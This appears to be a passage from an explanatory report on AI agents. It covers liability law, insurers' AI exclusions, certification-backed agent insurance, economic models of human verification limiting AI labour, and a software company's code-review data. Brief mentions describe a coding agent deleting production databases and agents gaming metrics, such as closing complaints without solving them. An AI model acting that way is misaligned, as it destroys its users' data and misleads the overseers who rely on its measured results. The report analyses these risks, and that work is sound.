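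Most of the drafts keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though Finland excludes it. A developer might use this defence for a flaw hidden in a model's weights, but it would have to show that no available test could have found the flaw. Developers therefore have a good reason to follow testing research and keep records.

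The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) compensates people for injuries and damage to private property or data, not companies for lost money, so it would not help the hospital group recover the $4,000 that its agent paid to a fraudster. It leaves claims based on contract or fault to national law. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault easier to prove, for example against a hospital that used an AI system without testing it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

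In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design. Courts have begun to consider similar questions without the bill. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, treating the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. The companies being sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the point. A California law in effect since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

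Between businesses, the contract usually matters more than any of this. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe a customer at about a year's fees. If the hospital group pays $2,000 a month for its invoice agent, a cap of one year's fees would be $24,000. If a fraudster then collected ten payments of $4,000, the group would bear at least $16,000 of the $40,000 loss, even if the vendor were entirely at fault.

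Professionals who supervise an agent may be liable too. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but it is unclear who would be responsible for a bad prescription renewal by Doctronic's AI in its Utah pilot. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told the programme that the courts have not worked out whether the company bears a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Patients at least have a doctor to sue while physicians approve every renewal in advance, but in the pilot's last phase most renewals would have no such doctor. Malpractice insurance ordinarily pays what its holder legally owes, so the policy may be worth little to an injured patient until a court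 decides what Doctronic owes.

Mello considers most of the 190 drugs low risk, but warns that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to wider uses.

### A thousand policies on one agent

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. This works best when the losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to firms that use agents, and each policy has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year whether or not the claims are correlated, but it must have far more money available if they are.

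| Correlation between claims | Funds needed to pay all claims except in about one year in 660 | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $10,800 |
| 0.01 | $66 million | $14,500 |
| 1 | $1 billion | $89,200 |

The premium covers the expected claims and an 8% annual return to investors on the funds beyond the first $10 million, but not the insurer's running costs. The middle row assumes the risk varies from year to year according to a beta distribution.

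The insurer will nearly always get between 4 and 17 claims a year if they are independent. If they are fully correlated, it will get none in 99 years out of 100 and a thousand in the remaining year. Few firms would pay $89,200 a year to cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Real policies fall between these extremes, because even copies of one version work in different contexts. If an update makes the invoice agent misread credit notes, the hospital groups will all claim and most building contractors won't. But a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the funds the insurer needs.

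Insurers also rely on past claims to set prices. A year of 1,000 independent policies, with about ten claims, gives a rough estimate of the risk. If the policies are fully correlated, the whole year counts as a single trial. By the rule of three, the insurer would then need 300 years without a claim to show with 95% confidence that the annual chance of a claim is below 1%. The developer may also replace the model three times in the first year, so even one year of records could cover several different models.

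Trout does not think the missing history is decisive, since every new risk starts without one. Insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. He adds that nuclear insurers did well with very little data. By the 1970s, they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one in 20,000. This record is encouraging, but reactor designs changed slowly enough for an estimate to stay useful for decades, which may not be true of AI agents. Testing an agent also gives insurers better information about how often it fails than about how many customers would claim on the same day.

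### Insurers start to exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI, so an ordinary liability policy might pay for a loss that an agent caused. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes this as "silent AI" coverage and compares it to the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering twenty years ago. It gives the example of an AI vision system that approves an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims from one error.

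The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* mentions insurers' concern about correlated losses across the industry. Berkley's exclusion, which it calls "absolute", applies to policies that protect directors and professionals. It covers claims over almost any use of AI, and even over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated.

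Verisk, which drafts the standard wording that most US insurers use for general liability, released three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest (CG 40 47) removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The second removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. The third removes cover for injury and property damage, but only from the part of the policy that covers a firm's products and finished work. Lyons notes that the definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content or responses, such as text or code, so it would apply to nearly every office agent.

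The phrase "arising out of" may be hard to apply. Suppose the building contractor uses an agent to draft a scaffolding plan, a foreman adjusts it, and a worker falls. It is unclear whether the injury arose out of AI. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh says it is impossible to separate AI from the other causes when it merely develops an existing risk. Marsh has an interest in keeping policies broad because brokers earn money by selling cover, but a court would face the same difficulty.

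It is not yet clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing to use Verisk's wording, but one of the wording's drafters didn't know how many had adopted it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies, and that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover.

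Insurers have acted before seeing many losses. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Lawsuits involving AI rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited by Insurance Journal. But most have been about issues such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders, so they are little help in pricing cover for an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

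Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. A typical cyber policy assumes a security breach, and an agent can do damage without one by using access that its owner gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. The insurer QBE treats AI as a "risk amplifier" and will still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions for losses that one model causes at many organisations at once, and for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

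Some British insurers have been more willing to name AI as a covered risk than US companies that remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026) reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, after Beazley took a similar step.

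### Cover that comes with a test

Specialist insurers are selling some of the cover that general insurers are withdrawing, and several of them test the agent first.

| Seller | Published limit | What the policy covers | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Up to $50 million | Harm caused by a certified agent | AIUC-1 certification, with tests every quarter |
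| Armilla AI | Up to $25 million per organisation | Model errors, agents' wrong decisions, leaked data, property damage, some fines | Independent certification of the system with each policy |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | None found | AI risks such as a model that performs worse than promised | – |

AIUC gave its $50 million figure at its launch in 2025, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC's prices depend on how safe the insured system is (Fortune, 2025). Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January, with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market (Armilla AI, 2026). Neither company has announced its prices. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes a joint product with the insurer Chaucer in which the AI limit is separate from $10 million of cyber cover, so a large AI claim cannot use up the cover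 for a hack.

These limits are small compared with the losses from a failure that reaches every customer. In the CrowdStrike outage, the average affected Fortune 500 company lost $43.6 million, more than Armilla's standard maximum. If the invoice agent's developer bought $25 million of cover and a bad update hit a hundred hospital groups at once, the policy would pay at most $250,000 per group on average.

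ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for customer support and sales, was the first company with an AIUC-1 policy. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, or about 417 per category. Even if they had passed every test, the failure rate in an average category could still be as high as 0.7%, by the rule of three (with 95% confidence). The tests are deliberate attacks, so the failure rate in ordinary calls may be much lower, but an insurer that pays for those failures would want to know that rate too.

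In August 2026, AIUC certified Lovable, whose agent builds software for people who mostly can't program. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) calls the arrangement more concrete than a voluntary code because someone stands to lose money if the controls fail.

But AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance policies those certificates make possible, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave overly generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. The strength of that reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, rather than the insurers behind it.

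Zeltser also notes that the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The building contractor would need to check whether the certificate covers the version it uses, and whether the policy would pay for a mistake with stage payments if nobody had tested how the agent handles them.

### Can insurers do the regulating?

Trout, who joined AIUC after finishing his research, thinks insurers could become private regulators of AI. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to set standards, inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. It may also have reason to fund research that no single customer would pay for. Fire insurers encouraged brick buildings in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. After US states in the 1910s made employers liable for workplace injuries, insurers sent in inspectors and safety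 engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery also contributed.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because software changes quickly and many customers share it. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, written in 2006, predicted that insurers would inspect their customers and charge less to those with better security. But for years, insurers relied largely on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. When ransomware attacks surged around 2020, losses jumped, and insurers raised prices sharply.

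Some insurers also found it cheaper to reduce liability than to reduce harm. After a breach, they supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account of what went wrong could be used as evidence of negligence. This made the customer less likely to lose in court, but it also made the same breach more likely to happen again. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, legal scholars who documented this practice, doubt that insurers will price AI policies in a way that makes firms safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the paper behind Trout's article, accepts that such failures are easy to find.

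The record has improved since. Many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require a few controls that work, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout reports that cyber insurance is profitable, which shows that insurers charge enough overall but not that their customers have become safer. The controls also may not carry over to agents. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. The figure comes from an article about Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk evidence to insurers.

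An insurer of agents could require one thorough test of each version on behalf of all its customers. It could also combine claims from a hundred hospital groups, which rarely tell each other about their errors. The insurer would be less useful to the building contractor, because a visit to study how one small firm handles stage payments could cost more than the premium.

Even crude premiums could restore part of the incentive that a negligence rule removes. If an insurer knows nothing about a firm's checking but charges by the number of invoices its agent handles, the firm pays something for the risk of each extra invoice. Such premiums would also raise the cost of running more copies, including careful ones.

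The largest risks remain mostly uninsured, and Trout writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much cover as they need. He warns of a repeat of the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers lost $32.5 billion and then restricted or stopped selling terrorism cover. Lenders often required that cover, so major building projects and commercial flights came to a halt, and the US government had to support the market.

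Trout's preferred remedy is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together, like one that covers American nuclear plants. By the arithmetic above, a handful of developers with similar models would spread the risk poorly. Trout concedes that pooling does little for catastrophes of this kind, and expects the benefit to come from the members inspecting one another.

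## When would checking limit the growth of AI labour?

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) treats production as a combination of many tasks. Each task goes to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages, machines eventually do everything. Otherwise the economy can settle into a balance, because automation lowers the cost of labour, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks for people.

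The price of an agent in such a model would normally be the cost of running it. But the buyer also pays for checking and bears the losses from errors that get through, so the agent is cheaper only if

a + k + x < wt

Here *a* is the cost of computing, *k* is the cost of checking, and *x* is the expected loss from the AI's errors minus the expected loss from a person's. A person would take *t* hours at a wage of *w*. The table applies the rule to four tasks with made-up figures.

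| Task | Person | Computing | Checking | Extra expected loss | Agent's total | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a delivery note | $1 | $0.02 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.12 | Agent, unchecked |
| Process an invoice | $10 | $0.10 | $5 | $0 | $5.10 | Agent, checked |
| Approve a supplier's new bank account | $10 | $0.10 | $5 | $20 | $25.10 | Person |
| Decide whether a roof is finished | $150 | $2 | $150 | $10 | $162 | Person |

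The last two tasks would stay with people even if computing were free. The agent lets through one extra $40,000 fraud in every 2,000 bank accounts it approves, and checking its opinion of the roof requires the same site visit a surveyor would make anyway. A cheaper way to inspect roofs could shift the roof task to the agent.

### When one step stays slow

A task that stays with people can hold back the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. If all tasks have equal weight, total output *Y* in their model depends on the output of each task, *Y_i*, as follows:

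Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. Even if every task but one had infinite output, total output could not exceed the output of the remaining task.

Suppose a clerk spends ten minutes on each invoice, including two on checks that no machine can do. Even if an agent did the rest instantly, the clerk could process at most 30 invoices an hour instead of six, a fivefold increase.

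| Speed-up of the other eight minutes | Rise in output per hour | Rise if checking took one minute instead of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 5.6 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 9.3 times |
| Instant | 5 times | 10 times |

Once the rest of the job is more than four times as fast, checking takes up most of the clerk's time, and further improvements in the agent add little to output. With the five minutes of review assumed in earlier examples, output could at most double. If checking took 1% of the original time, output could rise a hundredfold, and few firms would find that limit restrictive.

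These ceilings assume that every invoice needs a fixed amount of checking. They would be higher if firms could replace some checking with more of the other tasks. In a model like Jones and Tonetti's, output can rise by a factor of (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) when everything except checking becomes unlimited, where *h* is checking's initial share of labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *h* is 20%, the factor is five when σ is zero and 25 when σ is 0.5.

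Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the United States have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if the machines doing already automated tasks had kept improving. In a simulation where past patterns continue, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, simulated incomes become infinite around 2060, but only because machines take over the last tasks that had been holding back output.

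The numbers are preliminary, and critics think they are too low. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to whether weak links seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. But with faster growth, output would reach any fixed ceiling sooner. With the same number of workers, output would reach a fivefold ceiling in about 13 years at 13% annual growth and in about six years at 30%.

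Jones and Tonetti do not claim that checking will be the last slow task. Physical work or access to customers could be slower still.

### Two racing costs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the case for checking. The table gives the core formulas of its model in slightly simplified notation.

| Quantity | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to automate task *i* | c_A = i/K | Doubling *K* halves the cost for every task |
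| Cost to verify it | c_H = wt/S | Cost rises with the wait *t* before an error shows, and doubling experience *S* halves it |
| Share of tasks that agents do cheaply | m_A = share with c_A < w | The wage *w* is given |
| Share that people can afford to verify | m_H = share with c_H < B | The budget *B* is given |
| Measurability gap | m_A − m_H | The two totals matter, however much they overlap |
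| Verifiable share | s_v = share with c_A < w and c_H < B | The volume of work does not affect whether people can verify it |
| Experience | Change in S = T_m + T_p − dS | People learn by doing and practising, but not by checking |
| Alignment | Change in τ = (1 − τ)T_c − τη(m_A − m_H) | Agents drift whenever the gap is positive |
| Harm to others | X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a | Harm is proportional to the amount of unchecked work |

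*K* is computing power multiplied by the stock of public and private knowledge. Tasks with a higher *i* are harder to automate. *T_m*, *T_p* and *T_c* are the time people spend on routine work, on practice, and on steering and checking agents. Experience fades at rate *d*. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents do what people intend, and η is the rate at which it decays. *L_a* is the amount of agent labour in use. A negative gap counts as zero in the alignment formula.

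The verification formula includes the cost of waiting for results as well as the cost of the work itself. A compiler reports some programming errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. A surveyor might inspect a roof in an hour, but if she is responsible for leaks over the next ten years, the model counts all ten. Long projects are therefore very expensive to verify, even when the inspection is quick.

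Comparing the two costs with the wage and the budget sorts work into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify it | Verifying it costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do it cheaply | Safe industrial zone: matching bills to orders | Runaway risk zone: a 30-year maintenance plan for a hospital |
| People do it more cheaply | Human artisan zone: plastering a wall | Pure tacit zone: settling a feud between two departments |

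As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. If reviewers lose experience, tasks move from the left column to the right. Both changes add tasks to the runaway risk zone.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with 40 in the safe industrial zone, 30 in runaway risk, 20 in human artisan and 10 in pure tacit. Agents can do 70 tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 60, so the measurability gap is 10. This understates the problem, because agents do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to verify. The gap is smaller because the 20 artisan tasks count as verifiable even though agents don't do them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* acknowledges this but still makes alignment depend on the gap. If the ten tacit tasks became verifiable, the gap would close and alignment would drift towards perfection, even though the 30 risky tasks would be as hard to verify as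 before.

The harm depends on the verifiable share of the work that agents actually do, which is 40 tasks out of 70, or 57%. The formula instead gives the verifiable share of all tasks, which is 40%. If agents supply 1,000 units of labour and alignment is 0.9, the harm is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.57) × 1,000, or about 43 units.

### Losing the people who can check

Reviewers learn much of what they know by doing the work themselves. A clerk who has entered thousands of credit notes will notice one that looks wrong. If agents take over the routine invoices, new clerks never get that practice, a problem that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the missing junior loop.

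In its formula, experience settles at (T_m + T_p)/d, where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_p is the share they spend on separate practice, and d is the share of their experience they lose each year. If people spend half their time on routine work, do no separate practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year, it settles at 5. If agents then take four-fifths of the routine work, experience falls towards 1, and the cost of verification eventually rises fivefold. Experience declines slowly because today's experts keep most of what they know for some time, so verification costs rise by about 46% in five years and double in ten.

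Training exercises could prevent this, and AI could make them cheaper by generating realistic cases. The formula also leaves out what reviewers learn from reviewing. Someone who reads 100 invoices a day, and is corrected when she misses an error, surely learns from it. But experts' corrections also give developers data for training better agents, so the experts may help to automate their own jobs, which the paper calls the codifier's curse.

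Experts may be expensive even if there are enough of them. In an extension of the model, wages rise faster than experience, so the best reviewers work faster but charge more for each check. Firms would then hire them mainly where failures are costly to the firm itself, as in medicine or finance.

### What the model leaves out

The claim that verification limits output depends on the model's assumption that unchecked work adds nothing to routine output, even when it is correct. In the model, routine output comes from human time plus verified agent labour, T_m + s_v × L_a. If the hospital group stopped reading its 20,000 invoices, none of them would count as useful output, although 19,600 would still pay the right supplier the right amount.

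The model also accounts for harm from unchecked work by subtracting *X_A* from the resources available for consumption and investment. It assumes, without evidence for the rate, that each unit of misaligned, unchecked labour uses up one unit of output. The actual harm depends on the error, since paying a supplier's invoice two days late does far less damage than paying a fraudster's.

The core formulas do not limit reviewers' total time. A task counts as verifiable if one check costs less than the budget, whether agents do the task a hundred times or a billion. If agent labour doubles and *s_v* stays the same, verified labour doubles too. The paper says elsewhere that human attention cannot keep up with the volume of work and that firms will have to check samples, but the formula for *s_v* does not include this limit. The core model is therefore better at explaining why some kinds of work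 might go unverified than why checking would cap the total amount of AI work.

### How a worker decides whether to check

Firms also depend on individual employees to do the checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. When she delegates with checking effort *s*, the chance of success is

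p = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The AI gets a task right with probability *p_a* (65% by default), and the worker does so with probability *p_w* (75% by default). The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. The model deducts all of her effort from her payoff, but only 30% of it from her employer's. Doing the task herself takes 5(1 − β) points of effort, where β is her efficiency. Checking takes *s* points, and she detects an error with probability φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is her skill at checking.

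The worker's payoff rises or falls at a constant rate as she delegates more of her work, so her best choice is to delegate all of it or none. The table shows this choice for six workers under the default figures.

| Efficiency (β) | Checking skill (α) | Worker's choice | Checking effort | Success rate | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.24 | Does the work | – | 75% | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | Delegates and checks | 0.57 | 71% | 6.3 |
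| 0.75 | 0.50 | Delegates and checks | 0.80 | 77% | 7.6 |
| 0.73 | 0.15 | Does the work | – | 75% | 7.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | Delegates blindly | 0 | 65% | 4.9 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | Delegates and checks | 0.10 | 66% | 5.1 |

The second worker is almost identical to the first but slightly better at checking, which makes delegation worthwhile for her because it takes about half the effort of doing the task. But she makes more errors, and her value to the employer falls below 6.4, the default standard for being qualified. Her employer gains from her use of AI only when her checking skill reaches about 0.39. These workers care less about errors and more about effort than the employer does, but none of them is lazy or mistaken about the AI.

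A better AI can make a worker less successful and less valuable to her employer. When the AI's success rate is 65%, a worker with efficiency of 0.75 and checking skill of 0.15 does the work herself. If the AI's rate rises to 70%, she switches to blind delegation. Her success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and her value to the employer drops from 7.1 to 6.2.

Huang and colleagues suggest that employers could reward checking directly, if they can observe it. With a bonus of 0.2 per unit of effort, the fifth worker in the table starts checking, and her value rises from 4.9 to 5.3 after the cost of the bonus. But the same bonus leads the first worker to stop doing the task herself, and her value falls from 7.1 to 6.4. An employer would therefore need to know which kind of worker it has before offering the bonus.

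The default figures are illustrative, chosen to make the thresholds easy to see. The researchers also matched the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician was right on 17 of 38 cases alone, and on 15 with AI, which cut the time taken by about a third. That fits giving up accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) also shows that a worker who overrates the AI can cut her own effort so far that a more capable system lowers their joint performance. Careful checking is also harder to motivate when errors are rare. If a reviewer would need $5 to make a five-minute check worthwhile, and 2% of invoices are wrong, she has to expect a penalty of at least $250 for each error she misses. If one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, the penalty has to be at least $5,000. Qi and Wang cite a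 related finding by Bastani and Cachon that more reliable AI can make it harder to write contracts that keep people vigilant.

### Ways around the limit

Checking can cap the amount of AI work only while checking needs people, costs a lot and is compulsory. Each of these conditions could stop being true.

AI might do much of the checking. In the two-stage scheme described earlier, people read 2,340 of the hospital group's 20,000 invoices, so the same reviewers could support about 8.5 times as many invoices as if they read every one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* allows for AI reviewers by letting a firm pay for either a human check or the computing for an automated one, whichever costs less. It then multiplies the rate of drift by a penalty, because an agent and a reviewer built on similar models miss some of the same errors.

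The paper assumes that this penalty is much larger than 1 but does not estimate it. A reviewer with shared blind spots still catches some errors, as even a second copy of the same model did in the earlier example. Such a reviewer leaves a firm worse off mainly if managers trust it too much and cut back on human review. The penalty also matters little for what the paper calls easy verification, such as checking a mathematical proof.

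The contractor could also redesign the work so that it is easier to check. It could have the roofer flood the roof with water and send a video, instead of asking an agent whether the roof is finished. It could also pay the roofer in full in return for a ten-year guarantee. The roofer would then bear the risk of leaks, and can judge that risk better than the contractor can. In the model's terms, the water test shortens the wait before an error shows, and the guarantee moves the waiting to the roofer.

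Both changes have drawbacks. A guarantee is worth nothing if the roofer goes out of business. A roof that passes a water test in June can still fail under snow in January. Agents may also learn to pass the test without achieving its purpose. If the hospital group rewards an agent for closing supplier complaints quickly, the agent may close them without solving them.

Firms can also accept errors that are cheap. In the earlier sampling example, with 2% of invoices wrong, review was worthwhile only if the average error cost more than $250. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, that threshold rises to $2,500. More accurate agents therefore leave less work worth checking, as long as the losses are small and don't all happen at once.

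Li and colleagues offer a different reason why people might keep part of the work. Each further gain in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often does best to automate only partially and leave the remaining cases to people. For some tasks, an off-the-shelf model is already accurate enough. Someone who handles the cases an agent cannot do is making up for the agent's limited skill, though she may look like a reviewer. A better agent could take over more of her work, but more spending on checking would not make that possible.

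### A limit on quantity or a build-up of risk

The number of invoices that the hospital group's agent can handle in a month is the smallest of three amounts:

n = min(N, C/a, H/(su))

*N* is the number of invoices that need processing. The computing budget is *C* and each invoice costs *a*, so the budget covers *C*/*a* invoices. Reviewers have *H* hours, each review takes time *u*, and *s* is now the share of invoices that someone must review, so the reviewers' hours are enough for *H*/(*su*) invoices. Checking limits the total only if *H*/(*su*) is the smallest of these three amounts, because only then would another hour of review raise the total.

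Suppose the group takes over payments for several other hospitals and its volume rises to 60,000 invoices a month. Its computing budget would cover 100,000, but its ten reviewers, who have about 1,670 hours a month between them, can read only 20,000. The agent still gets 2% of invoices wrong, and the reviewers catch every error in the invoices they read.

| Share that must be reviewed | Invoices the agent handles | What sets the limit | Wrong invoices that get through |
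|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | Reviewers | 0 |
| 50% | 40,000 | Reviewers | 400 |
| 10% | 60,000 | Amount of work | 1,080 |
| None | 60,000 | Amount of work | 1,200 |

Reviewers limit the total amount of work done only if the group has to review more than a third of the invoices. Below that share, the agent does all the available work, and the shortage of reviewers leads to errors instead.

So it matters who decides how much review is enough. A buyer might refuse unreviewed work, as a bank might with a builder's safety calculations. A regulator might require a physician to approve every prescription, as Utah does in the first phase of its pilots. Insurers could make review a condition of cover, and courts could award damages against firms that skip it. If nobody requires review, the group will choose the share of work to review that minimises its costs.

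In the earlier liability example, the group saved money by reading less because suppliers bore most of the loss from each error. If the group had to compensate them, it would save money by reading everything. So the compensation rule determines whether the group runs short of reviewers or lets the errors through.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* reaches the same result with a formula. A firm chooses its verification budget *B* to minimise

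C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s_v(B))L_a

where *C(B)* is what it spends on verification and ℓ is the price it pays for each unit of harm. A higher ℓ leads to a larger budget, as does more agent labour, because the firm has more to lose. If ℓ is close to zero, the firm spends as little as it can and uses the agents anyway.

A cap on harm turns the risk back into a limit on quantity. If a regulator allows no more than *X* units of harm, agent labour cannot exceed

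X / [(1 − τ)(1 − s_v)]

In the 100-task economy, agents supplied 1,000 units of labour and caused about 43 units of harm. Capping harm at 20 units would limit their labour to about 467 units. They could still supply 1,000 units under the cap if people verified 80% of their work instead of 57%, or if better training raised alignment from 0.9 to about 0.95. More checking or safer agents could therefore increase output under a cap. To enforce the cap, a regulator would have to measure alignment and harm, which nobody can yet do reliably for most office work.

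A limit on quantity may also be temporary. If the hospital group had to review every invoice, the agent would still cost $5.10 an invoice, compared with $10 for a clerk, so the group would have good reason to hire 20 more reviewers. Many of the clerks whose work the agent had taken over could do the reviewing. A shortage of surveyors or senior doctors would last much longer, because they take years to train.

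Risk may be harder to reverse, because the losses from unchecked work can arrive long after a firm has dismissed the people who knew how to do it. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up the dangers of AI while delaying its benefits. When every task is essential, damage to one can stop the rest. For example, a hospital with excellent surgeons and modern equipment still has to cancel operations if an unchecked payment error leads its only anaesthetics supplier to stop deliveries.

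If someone insists on checking agents' work, unreviewed work should pile up and reviewers' pay should rise. If nobody does, the use of agents should grow quickly with little spending on review, and evidence of a shortage of checking would appear later, in complaints, repairs and insurance claims.

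## Is checking already the limit where AI agents work?

If checking limits how much work agents do, we should see queues for review and rising pay for reviewers. Agents' output should also grow faster than people's use of it, and firms should give agents more work wherever checking gets cheaper. Most of these signs could have other causes, though. For example, an app might go unused because nobody tested it properly or because nobody wanted another app.

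Most of the evidence comes from programming. Programmers took up agents early, and their tools record each change, who reviewed it and how long it waited.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed in a month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools, and it reached the target in the tenth month.

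| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so better AI tools or something else could explain it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

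The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Like the hospital group described earlier, the company ran short of reviewers' time, so it reduced the share of work that people reviewed closely. Reviews with a written comment grew only about 1.7 times. If the company had kept requiring such reviews for 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had written no more of them than they actually did, total volume would have stopped at about 1.7 times the old level.

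Pull requests queued up where people still reviewed them carefully. Before the surge, one in ten pull requests with a commented review took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped careful human review. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others of similar size to go from the first human review to a decision, although they went through no more rounds of revision.

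Lighter review has not visibly harmed the code so far. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers who made an AI-written change were no more likely to fix a bug in the same project afterwards than to add a feature. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found, or code that will be hard to modify next year. He and colleagues also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether AI had caused the extra bugs.

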